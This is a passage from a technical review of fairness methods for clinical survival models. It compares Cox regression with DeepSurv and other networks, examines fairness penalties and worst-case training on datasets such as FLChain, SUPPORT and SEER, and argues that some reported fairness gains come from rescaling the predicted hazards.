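It is also unclear whether the text model caused the differences, because Liu does not report the Cox model's accuracy by ethnicity or deprivation, and Cox may have had the same gaps. Accuracy also depends on how much patients differ. If the South Asian men in the sample were closer in age than the White men, any model that relied on age would rank them less accurately. Comparing the two models within each ethnic group would be more informative than either model's gap alone.

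### Missed deaths among older Black Americans

*Comparing Surface and Linear Estimates of the Black White Hazard Gap* (2026) argues more strongly for flexible models. It compares a regression with a neural network on data from 15,259 people in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. The network missed fewer deaths among Black women and men than the regression did.

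However, the two models differed in their inputs and training as well as their flexibility. According to the *Online Supplemental Material*, the regression left out physical and psychological measurements that the network received. Only the network's training gave extra weight to missed deaths. This weighting should make the network miss fewer deaths even if it ranks people by risk no better than the regression does.

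The threshold for predicting a death may also have affected the comparison. The researchers set the regression's threshold so that it predicted as many deaths as actually occurred, but they did not report doing the same for the network. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people die, and a model catches eight of them by flagging the 20 people at highest risk. The same model might catch 14 by flagging 100 people. It would miss fewer deaths, but its predictions would be no better, and false alarms would rise from 12 to 86. A fair comparison would give both models the same inputs and flag the same number of people with each.

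The network also showed that excess mortality among Black Americans peaked at certain ages, whereas the regression showed no significant difference between Black and White Americans after adjustment. But the regression had only one weight for race, and an analyst could have looked for peaks without a network by adding products of race and age. The study therefore does not show that a neural model is needed to find these deaths or to describe the disparity.

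### Gaps in existing linear scores

Linear scores already perform very differently across groups. Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues tested two of them on large US and UK datasets in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (2022). One was CHARGE-AF, which predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. In the largest dataset, of 4.75 million Americans, its C-index fell from 0.72 for people aged 45 to 54 to 0.57 for those aged 85 to 90.

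That drop is about ten times the gain from replacing QRISK3 with DeepSurv in the study by Rao and colleagues. Part of the drop occurs because age does little to help rank people who are all in their late eighties. Rao and colleagues likewise found that QRISK3 and DeepSurv were less accurate within a narrower age range, and that TRisk's lead grew.

CHARGE-AF ranked patients by risk about equally well in Black and White groups, but it classified the two groups very differently when Kartoun and colleagues counted a five-year risk of at least 5% as high. Among patients aged 75 to 84 who developed atrial fibrillation, the share identified as high-risk was 17 percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients. The score also gave fewer false alarms for Black patients, because it counts being White as a risk factor and so predicts lower risks for Black patients.

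The gap between the sexes was even wider. Among people aged 65 to 74 who developed atrial fibrillation, the share identified by the score was 31 percentage points lower for women than for men. The score uses height and weight but not sex, and women are shorter and lighter on average. Some of this gap would remain even if the predictions were perfectly calibrated. If women's true risks are lower, more of the women who develop atrial fibrillation will have had a risk below 5%, and a single 5% threshold will miss them whether a Cox model or a neural network calculates the risk.

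## Penalising differences in predicted risk between groups

A developer who finds gaps like those in CHARGE-AF can retrain the model with a fairness penalty. The first such penalties for survival models reduce differences between groups in average predicted risk, regardless of who later had the event. In one neural model, a penalty cut the measured gap between Black and White people by more than 99%, and the model still ranked people almost as well as before. However, the published scores suggest that much of this cut came from a change of scale that did not alter anyone's predicted chance of survival.

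### Three penalties for a waiting list

Keya and colleagues designed these penalties for Medicaid programmes called waivers, many of which pay for care that keeps older and disabled people out of nursing homes. States limit enrolment to contain costs, so eligible people are put on a waiting list. A survival model that orders the list, as in Maryland, is trained on records that can reflect past discrimination, and the penalties are meant to keep that discrimination out of the ranking.

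Keya and colleagues train linear Cox models and DeepSurv to minimize

loss = −log partial likelihood + λ × penalty

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a higher λ trades more accuracy for a smaller penalty. All three penalties use the relative hazard, r(x) = exp(f(x)).

The individual penalty adds up an excess over all pairs of people:

max(0, |r(xi) − r(xj)| − D(xi, xj))

Here D is 0.01 times the distance between the two people's characteristics, a tolerance like the one in Rahman and Purushotham's measures. This penalty doesn't use group membership.

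The group penalty is the largest gap between any group's average relative hazard and the overall average:

max over groups of |mean r in the group − mean r overall|

The intersectional penalty compares subgroups such as Black women and White men, using the logarithm of the ratio between their averages:

max over pairs of subgroups of |log(mean r in one) − log(mean r in the other)|

If the highest subgroup average is twice the lowest, this log-ratio measure is 0.69. A limit on the ratio between subgroups also applies to larger groups made up of them, because the average for a larger group, such as all women, must lie between the lowest and highest averages of its subgroups.

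Keya and colleagues chose λ using a held-out part of the training data. They picked the value that gave the fairest model on the chosen measure, as long as its C-index was no more than 5% below that of the unpenalised model. This rule allows a large loss of accuracy. A model with a C-index of 0.80 could lose 0.04, more than most of the published gains from replacing a Cox model with a network, and one with a C-index of 0.665 could lose 0.033, a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

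### Linear and neural models before the penalty

Medicaid waiting-list data are not public, so Keya and colleagues used three other datasets. COMPAS is a criminal justice dataset of 10,314 offenders, about 27% of whom reoffended during follow-up. FLChain has 7,874 people and SUPPORT has 9,105. The group penalty applied to race in COMPAS and to age, split at 65, in FLChain and SUPPORT. The intersectional penalty also included sex in all three datasets, and race in SUPPORT.

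The table shows the results on test data without any penalty. Lower values of the three fairness measures are supposed to indicate a fairer model.

| Dataset | Model | C-index | Individual measure | Group measure | Log-ratio measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Cox | 0.6648 | 0.4550 | 0.4198 | 1.0821 |
| COMPAS | DeepSurv | 0.6661 | 0.0128 | 0.2907 | 0.8660 |
| FLChain | Cox | 0.8030 | 1.8655 | 3.0027 | 2.8334 |
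| FLChain | DeepSurv | 0.8102 | 0.0119 | 0.0258 | 2.5268 |
| SUPPORT | Cox | 0.7375 | 1.1769 | 0.2836 | 0.8259 |
| SUPPORT | DeepSurv | 0.7379 | 0.3355 | 0.0373 | 0.2048 |

DeepSurv ranked people only slightly better than the Cox model, by 0.007 at most, but it scored as fairer on every measure in every dataset. Some of these differences are hard to believe. On FLChain, DeepSurv's group measure for age was 116 times lower than the Cox model's, although age strongly predicts death and both models ranked people about equally well.

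The same two models differ much less on the log-ratio measure. The average relative hazard of the highest-risk subgroup was 17 times that of the lowest-risk subgroup in the Cox model and 12.5 times in DeepSurv. DeepSurv therefore hardly narrowed the proportional differences between subgroups. Its relative hazards were probably just much smaller.

### A change of scale that looks like fairness

Adding the same constant to every log-risk leaves the partial likelihood unchanged but multiplies every relative hazard by the same factor. Suppose two groups of equal size have average relative hazards of 2 and 1. The overall average is 1.5, so the group measure is 0.5. Subtracting 3 from every log-risk multiplies all the relative hazards by exp(−3), or about 0.05. The averages become 0.100 and 0.050, the overall average becomes 0.075, and the group measure falls to 0.025. The first group's average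 is still twice the second's, so the log-ratio measure stays at 0.69.

The predicted survival probabilities don't change either. Breslow's method divides deaths by the summed relative hazards, so the baseline hazard rises by the same factor of 20. In the earlier example with three patients, the cumulative baseline hazard would increase by 4.92 instead of 0.245, and the first patient's survival probability would still be 0.51.

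A network can make this change by lowering an intercept, a number that it adds regardless of a patient's characteristics. Keya and colleagues' networks include intercepts, so training could in principle keep lowering the intercept of the most accurate model it can find. The group penalty would then approach zero for any value of λ and the likelihood would not fall, though in practice training stops before that happens.

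Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel (2019), in *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression*, explain that the linear Cox model has no intercept because an intercept would only rescale the baseline hazard. If the analyst centres every characteristic at zero, the average log-risk is also zero, so the average relative hazard cannot be less than 1. A linear model can still imitate an intercept if, for example, the data have one column for men and another for women, because giving both columns the same weight adds the same number to everyone's log-risk.

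Kvamme and colleagues also note that a neural Cox model may have more than one best solution, so they add a term that keeps log-risks close to zero. Such a term would penalise a large shift in log-risks.

If networks lower the group measure by rescaling and linear models cannot, the log-ratio measure should improve more reliably in the linear models. The next table shows the effect of the group penalty.

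| Dataset | Model | Group measure | Log-ratio measure | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Cox | 0.4198 → 0.0765 | 1.0821 → 0.2421 | 0.6648 → 0.6577 |
| COMPAS | DeepSurv | 0.2907 → 0.0010 | 0.8660 → 1.4588 | 0.6661 → 0.6607 |
| FLChain | Cox | 3.0027 → 0.2879 | 2.8334 → 0.7468 | 0.8030 → 0.7768 |
| FLChain | DeepSurv | 0.0258 → 0.0009 | 2.5268 → 0.7130 | 0.8102 → 0.8068 |
| SUPPORT | Cox | 0.2836 → 0.0628 | 0.8259 → 0.3772 | 0.7375 → 0.7081 |
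| SUPPORT | DeepSurv | 0.0373 → 0.0036 | 0.2048 → 1.0103 | 0.7379 → 0.6913 |

Both measures fell in all three linear models. In the COMPAS network, the group measure fell almost to zero, but the log-ratio measure rose. The highest-risk subgroup had 2.4 times the average relative hazard of the lowest-risk subgroup before the penalty, and 4.3 times afterwards. Lowering every log-risk by 5.7 would reduce the group measure as much as the penalty did, without changing the ratio between Black and White people's risks. The SUPPORT network shows the same pattern. The results for these two networks contradict Keya and colleagues' claim that all their penalised models did better than the ordinary ones on all three fairness measures.

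Another possible explanation for the COMPAS result is that the gap by race closed while the gap by sex widened, since the group penalty covered only race and the log-ratio measure covered both. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the network's relative hazards must have been tiny. Its individual measure was 0, which means that no two people's relative hazards differed by more than 0.01 times the distance between them. If people are typically five units apart, two subgroup averages can differ by only about 0.05. Since one average was 4.3 times the other, the lower one can be no more than about 0.015.

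Results with the individual penalty support the same conclusion. On COMPAS, the penalty reduced the individual measure to 0 in both the linear model and the network. The linear model did this by giving almost everyone the same relative hazard, and its C-index fell from 0.665 to 0.590. The network's C-index fell only to 0.650, and its highest-risk subgroup still had 2.3 times the average relative hazard of its lowest-risk subgroup.

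Rescaling alone cannot explain why the group penalty also reduced the network's log-ratio measure on FLChain, from 2.53 to 0.71. The penalty on relative hazards that Do and colleagues tested also narrowed the gap in predicted survival, so such penalties can change the predictions themselves.

It is also unclear whether the penalty acted on the log-risk or the hazard. Keya and colleagues use the same symbol for the hazard and for the network's output in the likelihood, which must be the log-risk. If the program penalised differences in log-risk, adding the same amount to all of them would not reduce the penalty. But an individual measure of 0 would then require nearly identical log-risks for everyone, which should have greatly reduced the likelihood. In the COMPAS network with the group penalty, the log partial likelihood fell only from −7.078 to −7.100.

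The shift is therefore an inference from the published formulas and scores. Keya and colleagues have released example code that could be used to test it by retraining the COMPAS network with and without the group penalty and comparing the average log-risks. If the penalty lowers the average by five or six and the ratio between Black and White people's relative hazards stays about the same, rescaling explains the result.

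On FLChain, the network with the group penalty also gave very poor survival probabilities. Its C-index was 0.807, but its Brier score was 0.738, compared with 0.225 for the ordinary DeepSurv. The Brier score was just as bad on the training data, so overfitting was not the cause. The network seems to have come close to predicting death for everybody, which would score about 0.72 because about 28% of the people in FLChain died.

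Rescaling alone should not cause this, because the baseline hazard compensates for it. The program may have combined a baseline from one scale with relative hazards from another, though that is only a guess. A hospital that checked only the C-index and the group measure would have accepted this model.

The simplest fix is to divide the group measure by the overall average relative hazard. In the example with averages of 2 and 1, this gives 0.33 both before and after the shift. Another option is to penalise differences in predicted survival probability, which do not depend on the scale of the relative hazards. Rahman and Purushotham did this for different reasons, objecting that Keya and colleagues' definitions ignore censoring and require a hazard, which some survival models do not produce.

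*A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) applies a penalty of this kind to a hospital's existing model. It blends that model's survival curves with those of a second model. The blend has to stay close to the original curves while reducing the average difference between groups over the follow-up period. A weighted average of two survival curves is still a valid survival curve, whereas adding a correction to a curve could make the probability of survival rise over time or exceed 100%.

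### Smaller differences in the same order

A model can reduce the log-ratio penalty by shrinking all its log-risks by the same factor, but not by adding a constant to all of them. Suppose two patients have log-risks of 2 and 0. The first patient's hazard is 7.4 times the second's, which means a predicted 88% chance of dying first. Halving both log-risks reduces the ratio to 2.7 and the chance to 73%. The first patient still ranks above the second, so the C-index stays the same.

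Something like this probably happened to the linear Cox model on FLChain. With the individual penalty, the ratio between the highest and lowest subgroup averages fell from 17 to 2.3, but the C-index rose slightly, from 0.803 to 0.805. The log partial likelihood fell from −6.37 to −6.71. The model apparently ranked people in much the same order as before but predicted much smaller differences between them.

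For a waiting list, only the order of predicted risks matters. If a penalty shrinks every difference without changing the order, the same people get care first, however much the fairness measure improves. The 5% rule cannot detect this because it is also based on ranking. Keya and colleagues could have compared how many people from each group reached the top of a waiting list, and how many of those who needed care soonest did.

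Shrinking can sometimes improve predictions. Keya and colleagues found that many penalised models had better Brier scores on test data, and concluded that the penalties reduce overfitting. That is plausible for a network, but much less so for a linear model with a handful of weights. *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models* (Keya, Islam and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, tested only linear models. In that version, the ordinary Cox model on FLChain had a Brier score of 0.130 on training data and 0.224 on test data.

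That model used only six characteristics and was trained on about 5,000 people, so it should barely overfit. Its C-index was higher on the test data (0.803) than on the training data (0.794). The difference in Brier scores therefore probably has another cause, such as how the score was calculated, and is little evidence that the fairness penalties corrected overfitting.

How much a penalty reduces accuracy also depends heavily on its settings. The individual penalty reduced the Cox model's C-index on COMPAS to 0.634 in the earlier version and 0.590 in the later one. The later version apparently allowed smaller differences between people, since the ordinary Cox model's individual measure was 0.455 there and 0.097 in the earlier version. A C-index of 0.590 is 11% below the original, well outside the 5% limit, but that limit applied only to the data used to choose λ.

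### When groups really do differ in risk

The group and intersectional penalties treat any difference in average predicted risk as unfair. As Hu and Chen point out, this is clinically wrong for age because older people do die sooner. The four subgroups in FLChain were women aged 65 or under, women over 65, men aged 65 or under and men over 65. In the linear Cox model, the intersectional penalty reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest subgroup averages of relative hazard from 17 to 1.9. A doctor who relied on the penalised hazards would underestimate older people's risk relative to younger people's.

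The same mistake could delay care for people on a Medicaid waiting list. The risk of entering a nursing home rises with age. If a penalty equalised predicted risk across ages and changed the order of the list, some younger people would move ahead of older people who needed help sooner.

Equalising predicted risk makes more sense when the recorded outcomes are wrong. COMPAS, for example, only includes offences that the justice system detects, so people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may appear to reoffend more often than others who behave the same way. If two groups have the same risk and only the records differ, pushing their average predictions together moves them closer to the true risk.

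A penalty on differences in predicted risk shrinks them whether or not they are real. Suppose that 10% of one group and 15% of another will have a heart attack, and that doctors record 90% of heart attacks in the first group and 70% in the second. The recorded risks are then 9% and 10.5%, so the true gap of 5 percentage points appears as 1.5. A penalty that closes the remaining gap increases this error, and the group with more heart attacks loses care. Correcting the predictions requires an estimate of how many heart attacks doctors miss in each group.

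Keya and colleagues offer three definitions of fairness because, they acknowledge, no single one can satisfy everyone with a stake in healthcare. None of the three uses patients' outcomes to assess predictions. Hu and Chen later retested penalties based on these definitions against worst-case training, which does use outcomes.

### Penalties on ranking errors

A penalty that uses outcomes can target mistakes and leave correct differences in risk alone. One such mistake is ranking two people from different groups in the wrong order. Suppose that in 100 pairs of a woman and a man, the woman dies first, and in another 100, the man does. A model that ranks 70 of the first set and 90 of the second correctly has an accuracy of 0.80 over all 200 pairs. This average does not show that the model gives the woman the lower risk in 30 of the pairs where she dies first, but makes the opposite mistake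 in only 10.

*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) proposes a version of the C-index that scores pairs within groups separately from pairs between groups. On FLChain, this version detected ranking errors between the sexes that disadvantaged women and that the ordinary C-index missed. The comparison included several Cox models, some with penalties, and one without sex as an input.

Leaving sex out of the model produced the largest difference between the sexes. Other characteristics in the data are correlated with sex, so predictions still varied between women and men, but the model could no longer adjust for sex directly. This fits the results of Do and colleagues, whose neural models overestimated women's risk when sex was not an input.

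Fairness-Aware Survival Modeling (FASM), published in October 2025, aims to reduce ranking errors both within and between groups. Its developers were concerned that a model might rank Black patients who die early as lower risk than White patients who survive. They tested FASM on US breast cancer records and reported fairer rankings with about the same overall accuracy as ordinary survival models. Unlike a penalty on average risk, FASM does not require Black and White patients to have the same predicted mortality.

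Ranking errors are awkward to penalise directly, because a small change in a model's weights usually changes nobody's rank and so gives training no direction. Kvamme and colleagues train Cox models with a smoother formula that could also serve here. For a patient i who has the event while patient j is still under observation, the loss is

log(1 + exp(f(xj) − f(xi)))

This loss is 0.69 if the two patients have the same log-risk, 0.31 if patient i's is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. A developer could average the loss over pairs in which a woman died first and a man outlived her, then over the opposite pairs, and penalise the difference between the two averages. Adding a constant to every log-risk would not change the penalty, because the loss depends only on differences in log-risk between patients. The penalty could still lead to levelling down, since it would also shrink if predictions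 got worse for the set of pairs with the lower average loss.

In *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, Nayan, Ranganath and colleagues used a national US database to predict survival after surgery to remove the prostate. They concluded that fairness-aware training made predictions more equitable "without compromising overall performance", but a hospital would still need to see the results for each group.

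### Comparing each patient with similar patients

Another penalty leaves out both outcomes and groups. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each patient's prediction with the average for similar patients. For DeepSurv, the penalty is the average over all patients of

(f(xi) − weighted average of f among patients similar to i)²

If a patient has a log-risk of 1.2 and similar patients average 0.6, the patient adds 0.36 to the total before averaging. Patients count as similar if their characteristics are within a set distance of each other, which Zhao and Ng measure after removing the main differences between the average characteristics of demographic groups. Closer patients get more weight, but in the main experiments the most distant ones still count about 97.5% as much as an identical patient, so the average is almost unweighted.

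Shrinking all the log-risks by the same factor reduces this penalty without changing the ranking. For example, dividing them by 10 makes the penalty 100 times smaller. Adding a constant to every log-risk does not change the penalty, because the constant cancels.

The average can also hide differences between individual patients. In an example from Zhao and Ng, a patient with a prediction of 0.5 has two neighbours with predictions of 0 and 1. The neighbours' average is 0.5, so the patient's prediction appears perfectly consistent. To check for this, Zhao and Ng also measured the differences between pairs of similar patients.

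Without a penalty, similar patients' log-risks differed by an average of 6.3 on FLChain, a 500-fold difference in hazard. On WHAS, a dataset of 481 heart attack patients, the average difference was 18. Similar patients could not plausibly differ this much in health, so the networks must have badly overfitted. The WHAS network had more than 2,000 parameters, but its training data included only about 200 deaths. The strongest penalty reduced the average difference to 0.01 on FLChain and 0.27 on WHAS.

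Zhao and Ng repeated the experiment with five random splits of the two smaller datasets, WHAS and ROSSI. ROSSI records the time to rearrest for 432 released prisoners. The table shows the averages for DeepSurv.

| Dataset | λ | C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHAS | 0 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| WHAS | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| WHAS | 100 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| ROSSI | 0 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ROSSI | 10 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
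| ROSSI | 100 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

On ROSSI, the penalty improved both measures. On WHAS, it improved the Brier score, but the penalised model ranked patients little better than chance. The unpenalised networks were easy to improve on, since both had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. Stopping training earlier or penalising large weights might have achieved much of the same improvement without a fairness penalty.

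The choice of which patients count as similar also affected accuracy. On WHAS, Zhao and Ng obtained a C-index of 0.724 when they set the distance so that 5% of all pairs counted as similar. Raising this to 20% lowered the C-index to 0.670, perhaps because the model then predicted similar risks for patients whose actual risks differed.

A quarter of the WHAS test patients had no similar patients at the distance used in the main experiments. They automatically scored as perfectly consistent, so Zhao and Ng recommend reporting how many patients have at least one similar patient. Patients with unusual combinations of illnesses are the most likely to have none, and if they have none, the penalty does not protect them.

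Zhao and Ng also warn that a model can treat similar patients consistently and still have systematic disparities between demographic groups.

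## Training for the worst-served patients

A developer can also train a model without deciding in advance which groups to protect. Worst-case training minimizes the error of the worst-served subpopulation above a minimum size, which might be Black women over 65 or patients with a combination of illnesses the developer hadn't considered. When Hu and Chen applied this method to the linear Cox model and DeepSurv, the gap in ranking accuracy between groups narrowed for both, but overall ranking accuracy usually fell. The linear model ended with the smaller gap in six of seven comparisons, but five of the seven differences were within the normal variation between training runs.

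### How worst-case training works

The developer chooses α, the smallest share of patients that the training should protect. Setting α to 0.1 protects any subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of patients. At each training step, the program calculates every patient's loss, finds a cut-off η, and adjusts the model to reduce the losses above it. Patients with losses below the cut-off don't affect that adjustment. The losses change with the model, so different patients may be above the cut-off at the next step.

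The program minimizes

worst-case loss = C × √(average of max(0, loss − η)²) + η

where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1), and η is the value that makes the expression smallest. At α = 1, it reduces to the ordinary average loss.

For example, if four patients have losses of 1, 1, 2 and 4 and α is 0.5, then C is 1.73 and the best cut-off is 1.59. Only the last two patients' losses exceed the cut-off, by 0.41 and 2.41. Each patient's weight in training is proportional to this excess, so the fourth patient gets 85% of the weight and the third gets 15%, whereas ordinary training would give each patient 25%. The worst-case loss is 3.71, compared with an average loss of 2.

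The formula gives an upper bound on the average loss of any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of patients. In the example, the worst-served half has an average loss of 3, so the bound is higher than it needs to be. Because the bound is loose, training relies on very few patients. At the best cut-off, the weights are as concentrated as if training used only n/C² of the n patients, which is a third of them at α = 0.5 but one in 163 at α = 0.1. FLChain leaves about 5,000 people for training, so at α = 0.1 the model would learn from the equivalent of about 31. A network is much more likely than a linear model to overfit so few patients.

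A patient's loss may be high because the model serves people like her badly, or because she died unexpectedly for reasons that nothing in her record could predict. The formula does not distinguish between these cases, so a small α can make the model fit noise.

Training requires no information about race, sex or age groups, but Hu and Chen used group labels to choose α. They picked the value that gave the smallest gap between known groups in held-out data. A hospital without those labels could not repeat this step, and Hu and Chen describe choosing α without them as an open problem. For the linear model, raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 on FLChain and SEER, or from 0.3 to 0.5 on SUPPORT, tended to improve the C-index but worsen the fairness scores.

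### Why the Cox loss needs special treatment

The theory behind the formula assumes that each patient's loss depends only on her own record, but in a Cox model it also depends on the other patients still under observation. When a patient has the event, her loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned, out of everyone under observation, to her being the one who has it at that moment. In the earlier example with three patients, the first patient's loss is −log 0.67, or 0.41. If the second patient had a higher log-risk, the first patient's loss would rise.

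One solution is sample splitting, which divides the patients at random into two halves. The program compares each patient in the first half only with patients in the second half who are still under observation. As long as the second half stays fixed, the losses in the first half do not depend on one another. The program then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Hu and Chen got worse results on most measures when they left out the swap.

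The loss from sample splitting provably approaches the true worst-case loss as the number of patients grows. However, the bound on the difference includes the factor 10C², which is 1,630 at α = 0.1, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a dataset of a few thousand patients.

The other solution is exact but works only for Cox models. Instead of estimating the baseline hazard in a second step, the program estimates it together with the log-risks. A patient who has the event at time t then has the loss

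−(log-risk + log of the baseline hazard at t) + predicted cumulative hazard up to t

and a censored patient's loss is just the last term, up to the time she left. No other patient's record appears in either. Breslow showed in 1972 that minimizing the average of these losses gives the same log-risks as ordinary Cox training.

Hu and Chen also tried ignoring the problem and putting the ordinary Cox losses into the worst-case formula. This shortcut has no theoretical justification, but it worked about as well as sample splitting.

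The shortcut and sample splitting share two weaknesses that follow from the Cox loss. A censored patient's own loss is 0 whatever the model predicts, so training can do little for a group whose follow-up is short. The loss also depends on when a patient dies. If a model gives 5,000 people the same risk, the first to die has a loss of log 5,000, or 8.5, while someone who dies when 100 remain has a loss of 4.6. The model is equally uninformative about both deaths, but worst-case training would concentrate on the earlier one.

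### Cox and DeepSurv before any constraint

In the later version of their study, Hu and Chen used FLChain (72.5% of people censored), SUPPORT (31.9% censored) and SEER data on 28,018 breast cancer patients (65.4% censored). They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and trained every model ten times, each time holding out a different fifth of the remaining patients to choose the settings. The first version, *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* (Hu and Chen, 2022), tested only Cox models and used SEER data on only about 4,000 patients.

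The table shows how the average results changed when DeepSurv replaced the linear Cox model, without any fairness constraint. The last column is Rahman and Purushotham's group measure, which penalises different predictions for similar patients in the same group.

| Dataset | C-index | Integrated Brier score | Censoring-based group measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLChain (by age) | 0.8032 → 0.8070 | 0.1739 → 0.1767 | 0.0044 → 0.0050 |
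| SUPPORT (by sex) | 0.6025 → 0.6108 | 0.2304 → 0.2417 | 0.0028 → 0.0046 |
| SEER (by race) | 0.7025 → 0.7095 | 0.2128 → 0.2200 | 0.0204 → 0.0249 |

DeepSurv ranked patients slightly better on all three datasets, and the gains were at least twice the standard deviation across the ten runs. Its Brier score and group measure were worse on all three. A likely explanation is that the network exaggerated the differences between patients, which would worsen both measures without affecting the ranking.

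The Brier score result may depend on how the researchers calculated it. Rahman and Purushotham (2025), in *Fair Federated Survival Analysis*, later retrained both models on FLChain, SUPPORT and what appears to be the smaller SEER file. The Brier score was 0.07 for both models on FLChain and 0.01 lower for DeepSurv on the other two datasets. The Cox model's score on FLChain was less than half the one Hu and Chen reported, although the C-indices were close (0.79 and 0.80), so the two teams must have calculated the Brier score differently.

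The results for concordance imparity are less consistent. The next table shows it in percentage points, so 1.00 means that the groups' ranking scores differ by 0.01. The table also includes DeepHit and SODEN, neither of which assumes proportional hazards. SODEN is a network that calculates the hazard by solving a differential equation.

| Groups compared | Cox | DeepSurv | DeepHit | SODEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
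| FLChain, age | 0.54 | 0.29 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| SUPPORT, age | 2.22 | 2.12 | 3.59 | 2.63 |
| SUPPORT, race | 1.42 | 1.74 | 1.23 | 1.69 |
| SUPPORT, sex | 1.43 | 1.62 | 0.59 | 1.75 |
| SEER, age | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| SEER, race | 2.52 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 2.49 |

DeepSurv had a smaller gap than the Cox model in two comparisons and a larger one in four. Only two of these differences exceeded one standard deviation (SD) of DeepSurv's results. The gap by age on FLChain was 0.24 smaller (SD 0.21), and the gap by race on SUPPORT was 0.33 larger (SD 0.26). On SEER, the gap by race was 0.08 larger (SD 0.12). These standard deviations understate the true uncertainty.

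DeepHit and SODEN also each had larger gaps than the Cox model in four of the six comparisons, though not the same four. Altogether, a neural model had the larger gap in 12 of 18 comparisons. Eighteen coin tosses would produce at least 12 heads about 12% of the time, and these comparisons are weaker evidence than 18 separate tosses because they share datasets and patients.

The gaps depended more on how patients were grouped than on how flexible the model was. On SUPPORT, DeepHit had by far the largest gap between age groups and by far the smallest between sexes. A hospital that checked only age could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the model from one that checked only sex.

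### The same models after worst-case training

Hu and Chen chose the settings for worst-case training by applying the 5% rule from Keya and colleagues to concordance imparity. The table shows the shortcut version's results on test patients.

| Groups compared | Cox C-index | DeepSurv C-index | Cox imparity | DeepSurv imparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLChain, age | 0.7959 | 0.8068 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
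| FLChain, sex | 0.7605 | 0.7699 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SUPPORT, age | 0.5722 | 0.5833 | 1.83 | 0.76 |
| SUPPORT, race | 0.5735 | 0.5798 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| SUPPORT, sex | 0.5734 | 0.5829 | 0.44 | 1.26 |
| SEER, age | 0.6927 | 0.6830 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| SEER, race | 0.6927 | 0.6830 | 2.31 | 2.58 |

DeepSurv's best result was on FLChain with patients grouped by age, where its imparity fell from 0.29 to 0.07 and its C-index fell by only 0.0002, although the original gap was tiny. But when patients in the same dataset were grouped by sex, reducing imparity from 1.08 to 0.49 lowered DeepSurv's C-index from 0.807 to 0.770, a loss almost ten times as large as its original gain over the Cox model.

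On SEER, worst-case training lowered DeepSurv's C-index by 0.027 and barely changed its gap by race, from 2.60 to 2.58. It lowered the linear Cox model's C-index by 0.010 and its gap from 2.52 to 2.31, a drop of less than half the standard deviation across runs. DeepSurv had ranked patients more accurately than the Cox model before this training, but ranked them less accurately afterwards.

On SUPPORT, both models' C-index fell by about 0.03. The Cox model's had been only 0.10 above chance, so it lost more than a quarter of its ability to rank patients. Its gaps by race and sex, however, shrank by about two-thirds. DeepSurv's largest improvement was in the age gap, which fell from 2.12 to 0.76. This was the only comparison in which DeepSurv ended with a smaller gap than the Cox model, and the difference was about three times the standard deviation.

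Neither model was clearly better across the seven comparisons. The linear model usually had the smaller gap, while DeepSurv usually had the higher C-index. The exception on C-index was SEER, even though it has the most patients and should suit a neural network best.

The SEER results by race are an exception to Hu and Chen's conclusion that the shortcut consistently had lower concordance imparity than existing fairness penalties for linear models, with a similar trend for networks. The individual penalty from Keya and colleagues, which also does not use group labels, gave DeepSurv an imparity of 1.57 and a C-index of 0.698, both better than the 2.58 and 0.683 from worst-case training. It also gave the linear model a lower imparity, 1.98 compared with 2.31, but a slightly lower C-index.

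Worst-case training without named groups lowers the highest losses wherever they occur, so it can narrow the gap between one pair of groups while widening it between another. For the linear model on SEER, the exact version reduced the gap by race from 2.52 to 1.30 but increased the gap by age from 0.94 to 1.70 in the same trained models.

Some of the models also gave useless survival probabilities. On SUPPORT, DeepSurv with sample splitting had a Brier score of 0.639, far worse than the 0.25 from predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone. It still scored a perfect zero on both of Rahman and Purushotham's censoring-based measures. When they retrained this version in 2025, its predicted survival times for patients who died were wrong by an average of 3,251 days, compared with 526 days for ordinary DeepSurv. An error that large suggests the network predicted years of survival for almost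 everyone, although about two-thirds of patients in the study died.

Hu and Chen report the overall C-index and the gap between groups, but not the C-index of each group or the loss on the worst-served subpopulation. Their results therefore do not show whether worst-case training helped the patients it is meant to protect.

### Why two studies disagree about DeepSurv

Before any fairness penalty was added, DeepSurv looked fairer than the Cox model throughout the experiments by Keya and colleagues, but slightly less fair on most measures in those by Hu and Chen. The main reason is probably that a network can shrink its relative hazards by changing their scale. This rescaling does not affect concordance imparity or the censoring-based measures.

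FLChain allows the best comparison because the two studies' Cox models had almost identical C-indices there (0.8030 and 0.8032). Hu and Chen calculated Keya and colleagues' group measure for age, apparently from survival probabilities instead of hazards. They got 0.191 for the Cox model and 0.192 for DeepSurv, so DeepSurv no longer had its 116-fold advantage.

The studies also disagree about accuracy on SUPPORT. Keya and colleagues report a C-index of about 0.738 for both the linear and neural models, while Hu and Chen report 0.603 for the Cox model and 0.611 for DeepSurv. Model flexibility cannot explain the gap between the studies, which is similar for linear and neural models. The number of patients cannot explain it either, because both datasets had 9,105. Hu and Chen used a version of the C-index that compares survival probabilities at the time of each event, but for a Cox model this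 ranks patients in the same order as the log-risk, because the predicted survival curves never cross.

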